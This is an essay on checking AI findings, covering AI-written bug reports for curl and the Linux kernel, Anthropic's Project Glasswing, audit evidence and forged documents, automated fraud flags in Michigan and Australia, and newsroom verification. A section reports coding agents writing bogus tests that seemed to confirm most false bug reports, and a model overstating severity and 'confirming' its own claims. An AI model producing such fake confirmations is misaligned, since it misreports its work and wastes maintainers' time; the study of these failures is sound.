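Suppose an AI reads the code of a photo viewer and reports that a picture file with a stated width of zero will crash the viewer. So far the developers have only a written argument. They can compare it with the code, but a false argument can look as good as a true one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report about curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The debugger output was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist in curl.

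Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested whether GPT-5 could identify invalid reports from their text alone. The reports came from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws. GPT-5 recognised only 28% of the invalid ones, and its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have scored by accepting every report. Zheng and colleagues also found bias among human reviewers. When similar reports received different verdicts, reporters with better reputations tended to get the favourable ones.

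A working proof of concept is much stronger evidence of a flaw than an argument that the flaw exists. For a flaw in a photo viewer, it would be a picture file that makes the program crash. Someone other than the reporter then opens the file in the current version to see whether the viewer still crashes, since the developers may already have fixed the flaw.

Finally, the maintainers, the people who look after the program, judge whether the flaw is reachable and whether it crosses a security boundary. A flaw is reachable if realistic use can lead the program to the faulty code. If the viewer rejects pictures of zero width before reaching that code, only an artificial test will cause the crash. A security boundary separates what a person is allowed to do from what they are not. A stranger's picture that crashes the viewer may cross one. If the viewer crashes only when its owner damages the settings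 file, the crash doesn't cross a boundary, because the owner could have closed the program anyway.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says that behaviour described in the documentation probably isn't a vulnerability, and that reporters often overlook this. He also says it rarely matters to maintainers whether a person or an AI found the problem.

### Can an AI write the test?

An AI can write the proof of concept itself, because whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what the AI believes. Like the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, a proof of concept can be hard to find but is easy to check. However, the test has to run the real program, and someone other than whoever wrote the test has to run it and look at the result.

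Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, gave two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 192 bug reports, half of them false. For each report, the agent had to write a working test or say that it could not. Claude Code produced a bogus test for 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex for 82. The researchers counted a test as bogus if, for example, it was a separate program that only imitated the software, or if it failed for a reason unrelated to the reported bug.

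The AnyPoC system divides the work of confirming a bug report among several agents. One looks for factual errors in the report, and a second writes a test and runs it. A third copies the test into a fresh workspace, runs it again and decides whether the result shows the reported bug. This third agent can't see the second one's reasoning and is instructed to trust its own run over any output it receives.

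Using the same models as the ordinary agents, AnyPoC produced bogus tests for 14 of the 96 false reports with Claude and 4 with Codex. The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports once. On the other half, which came from human users, AnyPoC produced 8 bogus tests with Claude and 1 with Codex, while the ordinary agents produced 45 and 40.

Some errors remain because an AI still interprets the results. At a pass rate of 4 to 15%, 2,500 false reports would leave roughly 100 to 365 bogus tests for people to sort out. Zhao and colleagues had about 2,700 reports to check after another AI program searched 12 large pieces of software, including the browsers Firefox and Chromium. Most were false or duplicates. With AnyPoC's help, three of the researchers reduced them to 121 new bugs. By the time of writing, the software's developers had confirmed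 108 of these, fixed 92, and added 46 of the tests to their own collections.

Not all of these bugs caused crashes. One in Firefox made a certain calculation slow without changing its result. AnyPoC's test timed that calculation at 165 milliseconds and a nearly identical one at 5.

A missing test is only weak evidence that a report is false. AnyPoC produced valid tests for 62 of the 96 true reports with Claude and 61 with Codex. Discarding every report without a working test would have missed about a third of the real bugs in this experiment.

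### Does the crash match the report?

Even a genuine crash can have a different cause from the one in the report. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Google's AI reviewer, Sashiko, reads proposed changes to the kernel and emails warnings to its developers. Wu and colleagues had their own AI system, ReproCue, try to write a test for each of 100 recent warnings.

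ReproCue crashed the kernel in 52 cases. The researchers then compared each crash with the warning by the kind of fault and the sequence of functions that led to it. The crash matched the warning in 49 cases, and in the other three ReproCue had triggered a similar fault elsewhere in the code. A more traditional tool, which generates huge numbers of inputs aimed at a chosen place in the code, caused 27 crashes, but only 9 matched the warnings, so the other 18 did not confirm them.

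Wu and colleagues sent the 49 matching tests to the kernel's maintainers, who answered 35 of the emails and confirmed 34 of the bugs, or 69% of the tests sent. Over one month, maintainers confirmed only 9.3% of Sashiko's text-only warnings. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 49 warnings had already passed a test and so were more likely to be true. Counting the 51 warnings without a matching test as unconfirmed gives a fairer figure of 34%. This is still well above 9.3%, although part of the difference may be that maintainers are more willing to answer a researcher than an automated reviewer.

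The tests also helped establish which versions had the flaws. Developers had accepted one faulty change into the main kernel before ReproCue demonstrated the problem. In two other cases, the fault still occurred in newer versions that should have contained a fix.

As with AnyPoC, failure to produce a test was weak evidence that a reported bug was not real. When Wu and colleagues tried ReproCue on 100 kernel bugs known to be real, it reproduced 64. Some bugs appear only on a particular type of processor, with a certain device attached or when two operations happen at almost the same moment. Sixty-one of the 100 Sashiko warnings needed a non-standard test set-up.

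### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began a much larger search, Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models that designed the proteins, so they could look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), the open-source scan had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by 22 May, and the model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.

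People then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 reported flaws. Six outside security firms did nearly all of this work, and Anthropic did the rest. The assessors tried to reproduce each flaw and rated its severity again. They found 1,587 (90.6%) valid and rated 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical.

Anthropic applied the second percentage, 62.4%, to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This assumes that the 1,752 assessed candidates are typical of the other 4,450, but Anthropic did not explain how it chose them. If it chose them randomly, 62.4% should be accurate to within two or three percentage points. If the assessors started with the most convincing reports, the percentage is probably lower for the rest. If it were half as high for the rest, for example, the total would be about 2,500. Neither estimate covers the 16,817 candidates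 with lower ratings or the flaws that the model missed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. When Anthropic published its own update, before Schneier's post, it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. That update had already addressed both objections. By convention, people who find vulnerabilities wait 90 days before publishing them, and Anthropic expected many more fixes before that period ended. It also said that it was probably missing some fixes that developers had made without a public notice, and that maintainers already had too many reports to deal with. It was withholding details because attackers could use them until users installed the fixes. This is a good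 reason for delay, but outsiders can't repeat the checks in the meantime.

Anthropic lists findings in a public ledger as it reports them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger.

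| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Duplicate | 2 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 2,096 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 |

Garrity argues that the larger number of withdrawals casts doubt on Anthropic's claim, which by then was that 91.4% of findings are valid, but the ledger doesn't establish this. Withdrawn findings make up only 9% of the ledger, so even if all of them were false, that is about as many as Anthropic's figure implies. Withdrawing a report is also quicker than fixing a flaw, so withdrawals may be overrepresented among the early outcomes. The ledger doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure either, because more than three quarters of the findings had no final outcome.

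It is also unclear how many of the withdrawn findings anyone had assessed before they were reported. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without further assessment, because those maintainers had asked for them directly.

The evidence on severity is clearer, and it suggests that Claude often overstates how serious a flaw is. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity presents this as a problem for Anthropic's claims, but Anthropic had itself reported a similar result. The outside firms kept the high or critical rating for 62% of the candidates they assessed. If the maintainers never raised Claude's ratings, they kept it for 56% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical.

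VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but Garrity's counts come from Anthropic's ledger, so others can repeat them. Garrity also found that a separate Anthropic dashboard listed 421 fixed findings, more than twice as many as the ledger. Another 18 findings concerned flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Some of the best evidence that Mythos Preview finds real flaws comes from organisations that checked their own code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Mozilla's developers knew the browser and had to fix the flaws themselves, so they had little reason to accept false reports.

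### What happened at curl

The curl project has received AI reports of widely varying quality, and Stenberg has written about them throughout. Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported vulnerabilities. It eventually confirmed 87 and paid more than $100,000 for them.

Stenberg says that more than 15% of reports in the early years described a real vulnerability. In 2025, fewer than 5% did. Language models had plainly written many of the reports, and he suspected that others came from people misled by AI. Disproving a report could take a long time, so the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

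The reports improved from about March. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at around 16% by April. Ending the payments may have driven away people who wanted easy money, but AI tools had also improved, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The reports improved, but the work did not decrease. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project had received in a two-month period two years earlier.

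That month, Stenberg (2026) described a scan by Anthropic's model Mythos in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Someone with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about limitations already described in curl's documentation.

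According to the report's note on methods, "confirmed" meant that the AI had inspected the source code again for each candidate flaw. This was weak confirmation, because the same model was checking its own argument and no maintainer had yet judged whether the flaws mattered.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he also wrote that AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer easy bugs left to find. Its results on curl are therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a less thoroughly searched program.

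Anthropic's tools did later find a serious flaw in curl, which Luna Tong, who works at the company, reported on 15 September. She had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source software. Her report included everything needed to reproduce the flaw, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. The project rated its severity high, the first such rating since 2023. According to Stenberg (2026), the team brought its next release forward to 14 October, with fixes for this flaw and 21 less serious ones.

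In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities at once, along with tests that reproduced them. Stenberg gives the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| AI scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described something that needed fixing, so the precision was 91% for finding bugs but 11% for finding vulnerabilities. The tests could show what curl did, but the maintainers had to decide whether that behavior could harm anyone. One of the four remaining reports had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

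Even the maintainers sometimes find it hard to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided it was "just a bug". By November the project had deliberately raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with earlier figures.

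### Too many reports for the maintainers

Curl raised its standard partly because it was getting too many reports. Stenberg says AI tools often combine curl's many options in ways that no real user would. The result may be unexpected, but treating it as a vulnerability means writing a public warning that thousands of organisations have to act on.

Overworked maintainers have a reason to dismiss reports, so their final judgement can depend on how many reports the AI produces, even though it doesn't depend on the AI's opinion. Two arrangements limit this danger at curl. If the project refuses to list a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal under the rules of CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, curl has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can dispute the verdict, but attackers can read about these flaws before users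 have the fixes.

The project also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg says the relief was immediate, and the maintainers went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He expected that people might save their reports for August.

Other projects are under similar pressure. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to fix them. Large companies can assign staff to their own code, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

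Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, submitted between January 2024 and September 2026. They used language models to classify the reports, and people resolved the cases where two models disagreed. The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of the reports involving AI, a person had noticed the problem and used AI to investigate it or write it up, but in 396 of them the AI had found the problem itself.

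Maintainers never gave a clear verdict on 62% of those 396 reports. Fewer than a fifth received any reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Projects closed 160 of the reports within 90 days, but 96 of these had no clear verdict, and 71 had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little incentive to investigate a problem that no user has encountered. The reports without a clear verdict are unresolved rather than false positives.

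The odds of being judged valid were 2.25 times as high for reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug as for otherwise similar reports. Using AI to write the text made no clear difference. Reproducing the bug may not have caused the better verdicts, since people who take the trouble to do so may be more careful in other ways.

Maintainers also rejected 24% (8 of 34) of the tests that AI had written, compared with 5% of other tests. The 24% figure is uncertain because the sample is small, but it fits what Zhao and colleagues found when coding agents checked their own work. A bogus test can add to maintainers' work, because they have to find out why it fails before they can return to the original claim.

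Stenberg therefore asks reporters to do more of the work. He wants a short explanation in their own words, a test the team can run, the affected version and, if possible, a proposed fix. He points out that a project has only a few maintainers, while an almost unlimited number of people can send them reports.

Liu et al. tried a similar approach with 53 bugs that AI had found. They reran each test on the latest version of the software, had colleagues check that the test used the software correctly, and named a person to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, rejected 2, and had not yet decided on the other 14.

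## What counts as outside evidence in auditing and fraud detection?

Auditors can't rerun a past sale the way a developer can rerun a program to see whether it still crashes. They have to work out what happened from documents and from the people involved, some of whom may have a reason to lie. Auditing standards therefore include extensive guidance on where evidence should come from.

### How a financial audit works

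A company writes its own accounts, which show what it earned, owns and owes. Investors and lenders can't inspect its books, which is why many companies have to pay an outside auditor to do it. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The opinion doesn't guarantee that every figure is correct.

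A company's accounts are compiled from journal entries, each of which records one event in at least two places. If a company sells pumps for £480,000 on credit, the entry adds £480,000 to both its sales and the amount customers owe it. A large company can make millions of entries a year. Auditors traditionally examine the biggest ones, some with known warning signs, and a sample of the rest.

AI changes how auditors choose which records to examine. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed the six largest audit firms, and its *Thematic Review* (2025) describes machine learning that can go through every journal entry or sale and pick out unusual ones. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG's system scores millions of entries and that Deloitte uses AI on contracts and board minutes.

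The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes how an invented firm might use a language model to choose which contracts to test. The model first extracts passages that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue. Some are simple to recognise, such as a refund clause. Others need judgement, for example about whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once, and the model assesses those separately. An ordinary program then combines the results into a score for each contract, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

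The AI's score only helps auditors decide where to look. The FRC warns that a procedure covering every item may provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing. A firm that says it "analysed 100% of transactions" may have had AI score two million entries and people check 200 of them.

### Following one flagged sale

Suppose the AI flags a £480,000 pump sale because the finance director entered it personally on the evening of 30 December, a day before the financial year ended. The auditors could compare the entry with the invoice, but if the director invented the sale, they probably also wrote the invoice to match.

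Auditors rank evidence by its source to avoid this kind of shared error. Under the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), which is now in force despite its title, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is in documentary form.

The auditors therefore write to the customer and ask how much it owed the pump company on 31 December. They leave the amount blank, because a busy clerk might agree to a printed figure without looking it up. This is a simple form of blinding, but fewer customers reply when the amount is blank.

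Suppose the customer answers that it owed nothing. Auditors call such a difference an exception. It doesn't prove fraud, because the pumps may have been on their way. The auditors check the shipping record and find that the pumps left the factory on 3 January. In February, £480,000 arrives from the customer's bank account. The sale was real, but under ordinary delivery terms it belonged in the following year, so the company overstated this year's sales by £480,000.

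The later payment shows that the customer owed the money, but not when the sale took place, so it could not have revealed this error by itself. The shipping record gives the date the pumps left but doesn't show whether the customer had agreed to pay for them.

If the customer hadn't replied, the auditors could not have taken that as agreement. The UK standard prohibits letters that ask for an answer only if the customer disagrees, because a customer who doesn't answer may not have opened the letter.

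### How a forger gets past the checks

Each of these checks can fail if the evidence passes through the finance director's hands. For example, the director can email the auditors a forged shipping record with the carrier's logo. The record looks like outside evidence, but its reliability depends on the director.

A confirmation letter fails in the same way if the director supplies a false address for the customer. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, admitted that he had forged bank statements for years and given the auditor a post office box he controlled as the bank's address. When the auditor wrote to it, Wasendorf forged the reply. The fraud collapsed in 2012, when the industry's regulator began to get balances from banks electronically. More than $200 million of customers' money was missing.

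The later payment is harder to fake, but the director can send the company's own money to an accomplice, who pays it back as if it came from the customer. The bank statement is then genuine even though the sale is false. A real customer can also confirm a real order without mentioning a side agreement to return the pumps in March. The auditors can ask the customer to confirm that no such agreement exists, but this doesn't help if the customer is part of the fraud.

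Under the UK standard, auditors should test the addresses before they send anything, and they can telephone a customer to ask whether it really sent an email. Even an unexpectedly high number of replies can be a warning sign of fraud.

Getting data straight from a bank's computer system avoids the false address, but the FRC points out that it may show that a balance is accurate without showing that the information is complete. The auditor might confirm the £2 million in one account and never learn about a loan that the company left out of its books.

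### What the standards now require

The US regulator, the PCAOB, has a rule for outside documents that reach the auditor through the company, reproduced in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Its examples are cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders, much the same records that would support the pump sale. The auditor must find out where the company got the information and what the company did with it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the information, or test the company's controls over receiving and processing it.

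In September 2025, before the rule took effect, the PCAOB relaxed the second part. It will not penalise auditors for skipping the separate test if they conclude there is at most a remote possibility that someone altered the information enough to make it unreliable. This saves work on routine records but relies on the auditor's impression of the company, which a competent forger will have tried to make favourable.

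The same amendments deal with items that software flags. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, warned that an auditor who doesn't properly investigate these items may miss misstatements. *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* also describes the opposite risk, that auditors avoid useful software because they are unsure whether the rules allow it.

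Many other countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed new versions of three of them and chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, lists the main changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, while now they only have to consider it. Authenticity would be one of five qualities to think about, along with accuracy, completeness, credibility and absence of bias.

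The proposals would also delete guidance that lets auditors accept records as genuine, but auditors still wouldn't have to consider whether every document is authentic. A false shipping record could still go undetected if nothing about it looked suspicious.

The IAASB also wants to drop the requirement that auditors directly test every significant type of transaction and balance, however low they think the risk is. It would have auditors judge at the end whether they have enough evidence. This change could matter more as AI takes over the choice of what to examine, because the existing rule gives some protection against a search that wrongly rates a whole area as safe. Without the rule, more would depend on the initial assessment of risk.

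The dates below come from PCAOB and FRC pages and the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) and fact sheet on fraud (2025).

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB amendments to AS 1105 and AS 2301 | Analysing electronic information | Apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| ISA (UK) 505 | Outside confirmations | Applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
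| ISA 240 (Revised) | Fraud | Applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| ISA 500, with ISA 330 and ISA 520 | Audit evidence and responses to risk | Drafts open for comment until 15 December 2026, final versions planned for late 2027 |
| ISA 505 | Outside confirmations | Board to review a draft in December 2026, consultation planned for February 2027, final version planned for early 2028 |

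For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the PCAOB's amendments first apply to the 2026 accounts, so it is too early to know whether the amendments help auditors catch more false documents. The revised ISA 500 would take effect about 18 months after the IAASB approves it, so probably not before 2029.

### Do audit firms know whether their AI works?

The FRC's 2025 review found that none of the six firms formally measured how their automated tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically so they could manage software licences. According to the review, one firm had set performance targets for usage, though Accountancy Age reported that the targets were for the tools' contribution to quality.

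All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But only two stated the tools' limitations in their approval documents. The firms also acknowledged that their approval procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI and were planning changes. The review describes answers the firms gave in the second quarter of 2024, so their practices may have improved since.

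Firms could at least measure a tool's precision, because auditors already investigate the flagged entries and would only have to record how many are misstated.

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC says monitoring a tool's errors and its effect on audits may provide valuable information, which is weaker than requiring it.

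In the guidance's example of an AI summary of board minutes, the auditors still have to read the minutes themselves. In its contract example, nobody has to review the AI's classification of each contract, but the auditors must compare the overall result with what they know about the company and watch for signs that the tool is missing risky contracts.

The FRC also suggests having one language model review another's work, because different models may have different biases. The second model can catch some errors, but the experiments on correlated errors give little reason to treat it as an independent check. The IAASB is writing guides to managing AI tools and plans to approve them all by June 2027.

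### Michigan's unemployment system

Auditors investigate a flag before they call it a misstatement. Some public agencies have treated the flag as the finding.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared what people reported when claiming unemployment benefits with other records, including wages reported by employers, and flagged differences as possible fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it performed the same role as an AI search.

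One of the comparisons had a basic flaw. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported income by week. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, alleged that MiDAS spread the quarterly wages evenly over all the weeks.

Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Averaging her earnings over the quarter assigns $500 to every week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000. Her employer's figure is outside evidence and may be correct to the dollar, but it can't show in which weeks she earned the money or whether she meant to deceive anyone, which fraud requires.

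Asking the employer for the claimant's last day of work and weekly pay would have been a useful check. Instead, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally given false information. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could record fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

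The MiDAS questionnaire relied on the accused to check the fraud flag. A person who never saw the questionnaire could not disprove even a false flag. An auditor who gets no reply has to look for other evidence, but MiDAS treated a missing reply as enough to confirm the flag. Among people who did not respond, it therefore confirmed every false flag along with the true ones, so the check could not improve on the precision of the original data match.

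The agency later reviewed its fraud decisions from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud finding was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages amount to about 44,000 wrongful fraud findings, or 70% of the total. The often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 of the automatic decisions. The agency was judging its own work, so it had little reason to exaggerate the errors. Some of the people it cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

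The cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, although they may have been different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud. An employee who looks only at the flag and the data behind it has no new evidence and may be inclined to trust the computer.

The courts considered whether the procedure was lawful. In *Cahoo* (2019), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that agency officials had denied them a fair procedure. The court had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' account was true, so it did not decide the facts. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state then agreed to settle that case for $20 million.

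Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar calculation on a larger scale. From 2016 it spread people's annual income from tax office records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits. Officials could previously get payslips from employers before claiming a debt, but the new scheme left recipients to find old payslips themselves, according to the Royal Commission into the scheme (2023). In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, people did examine the files, some of which a self-learning risk model had selected. But the tax authority could demand a whole year's benefits back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and a parliamentary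 committee reported in 2020 that parents often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. Parents who didn't know which document was missing couldn't send it, so the lack of a reply was very weak evidence about whether the family was entitled to the money. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for violations that included using nationality in the risk model.

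## How do journalists verify what an AI has found?

Journalists have less power than auditors to get answers. A company that wants a clean audit opinion has to cooperate with its auditor, but nobody has to talk to a reporter, and the people who know most about a story often want to keep it quiet. Reporters therefore check an AI's findings against whatever evidence they can get. They look for original documents and people with direct knowledge, visit the places involved, and ask the subject of the story to respond.

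Journalists use AI to narrow down the material. Zach Seward, who leads AI projects at The New York Times, gave several examples in a 2024 talk, *AI news that's fit to print*. The news site Quartz had 200,000 documents from a leak about the tax haven of Mauritius. Tax specialists marked interesting passages in a sample, and a model then found other documents that resembled them. The Wall Street Journal used a model to look for old lead-covered cables in street photographs. Its reporters then tested for lead at many of the sites and often found extremely high levels. The test results did not depend on the photographs, and they showed that people near the cables might be exposed to lead, which no photograph could show.

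### The search for spy planes

One of the best explained examples is from 2017, long before today's language models. American police and intelligence agencies fly surveillance planes over cities, and some hide them, as the FBI does by registering its planes to fake companies. BuzzFeed News trained a program to find such planes, and its reporter Peter Aldhous described the work in CJR's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017).

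Aldhous had four months of flight records for almost 20,000 planes from the tracking website Flightradar24. For each plane, he calculated how sharply it turned, how fast, high and long it flew, and how large an area it covered. He then trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees, on almost 100 planes known to belong to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security and 500 planes chosen at random. The program gave every plane a probability of belonging with the known FBI and Homeland Security planes. It relied most on how sharply the planes turned, because spy planes tend to fly in tight circles.

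A high probability meant only that a plane flew like a government spy plane. Planes that carry skydivers also circle over a small area, and the program flagged several of them.

To find out who was flying the others, BuzzFeed News checked official records. One flagged plane belonged to Global Geo Mapping. Documents from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) showed that the company was a front for the border agency, and that its planes carried cameras and equipment for listening to radio conversations. The contact number in the registration belonged to Universal Studios, which uses it in films.

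Official records could also be misleading. Two of the flagged aircraft were Air Force spy planes converted from civilian aircraft, but their transponder codes matched the registrations of a powered parachute and a photographer's small drone. The planes were still transmitting codes linked to their old registration numbers, which the authorities had since given to other owners. Aldhous worked this out from the history of the numbers and from where the planes circled. A reporter who checked only the current registrations would have wrongly ruled out both planes.

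The people behind the flights did not always give reliable accounts either. The head of a company called SciFly said its plane had been watching porpoises near San Francisco, not working for the military. A marine research centre confirmed that it had a porpoise project with SciFly, but said the dates didn't match. Most of the circling was over land. US Special Operations Command later confirmed that the flights had supported naval training.

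Some candidates remained unresolved. A plane registered to Five Point Aerial Survey had a registration number in the same style as those of the Palm Beach County sheriff's planes, but the sheriff's office would neither confirm nor deny owning it. Based on the evidence, Aldhous could write only that the company "seems to be a front".

### Counting bomb craters in Gaza

In December 2023, The New York Times published an investigation into how often Israel had used 2,000-pound bombs in southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. No official count existed. *Visual Evidence Shows Israel Dropped 2,000-Pound Bombs* explains how reporters used an AI tool to search satellite images for craters.

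The tool flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters looked at every one and threw out shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict. They measured the rest and kept those about 40 feet (12 metres) or more across, because experts said that usually only a 2,000-pound bomb leaves a crater that large. They ended up with 208, found in satellite images and drone footage.

The share of items kept (208 of 1,600, or 13%) doesn't measure the tool's precision at finding craters. Some of the roughly 1,400 items that dropped out were real craters too small for the story, and the Times did not say how many.

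The reporters mostly checked the tool's results against the same kind of images that it had searched. This was less independent than visiting each site, but the war made visits almost impossible. A blurred image could cause errors by both the tool and a person, although a person can recognise a water tower that a program has labelled as a crater. Measuring a crater's width also checked something that the tool had not determined. To link a wide crater to a particular bomb, the reporters relied on the experts' rule of thumb.

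Other evidence supported the general conclusion but did not confirm individual craters. American officials told the Times that Israel was relying heavily on 2,000-pound bombs because they destroyed tunnels faster than smaller bombs did. The Israeli military did not dispute the count. A spokesman said it would look into such questions "at a later stage" and that it took feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

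### Language models and large document collections

Reporters now use language models for similar searches of text and recordings. Freedman (2026), an investigative reporter at the Times, told a Norwegian journalism conference that AI had helped produce dozens of the paper's stories, including some from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But newsrooms rarely publish how many of a model's suggestions were wrong, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

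ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published its method for a story in early 2025. Senator Ted Cruz had released a list of more than 3,400 science grants that he said promoted left-wing causes. ProPublica asked a language model to suggest why each grant might be on the list and to quote the words that pointed to that reason. ProPublica also instructed the model to leave an answer blank if unsure. Staff then confirmed every detail they planned to publish and contacted the people and agencies they named.

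One grant was for research on the evolution of mint plants. Its description used "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. Anyone can check that the description contains these words, but reading it can't confirm that they were the reason Cruz's staff listed the grant.

Reporters can check a possible finding more quickly if they ask the AI for the exact words, because they can then search the original for them. Reporters at the Times also checked AI output against the original for a 2024 story based on more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of election activists. Software transcribed the recordings and language models helped find important passages, but reporters compared every quotation with the recording rather than relying on the transcript, which was also an AI's output.

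### Quotations and books that did not exist

Several publications have printed AI fabrications that a simple check would have caught. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer reading list, supplied by an outside company, in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The authors were real, which made the titles plausible. The freelance writer admitted he had used AI and had not checked the result, which he could have done with a library catalogue.

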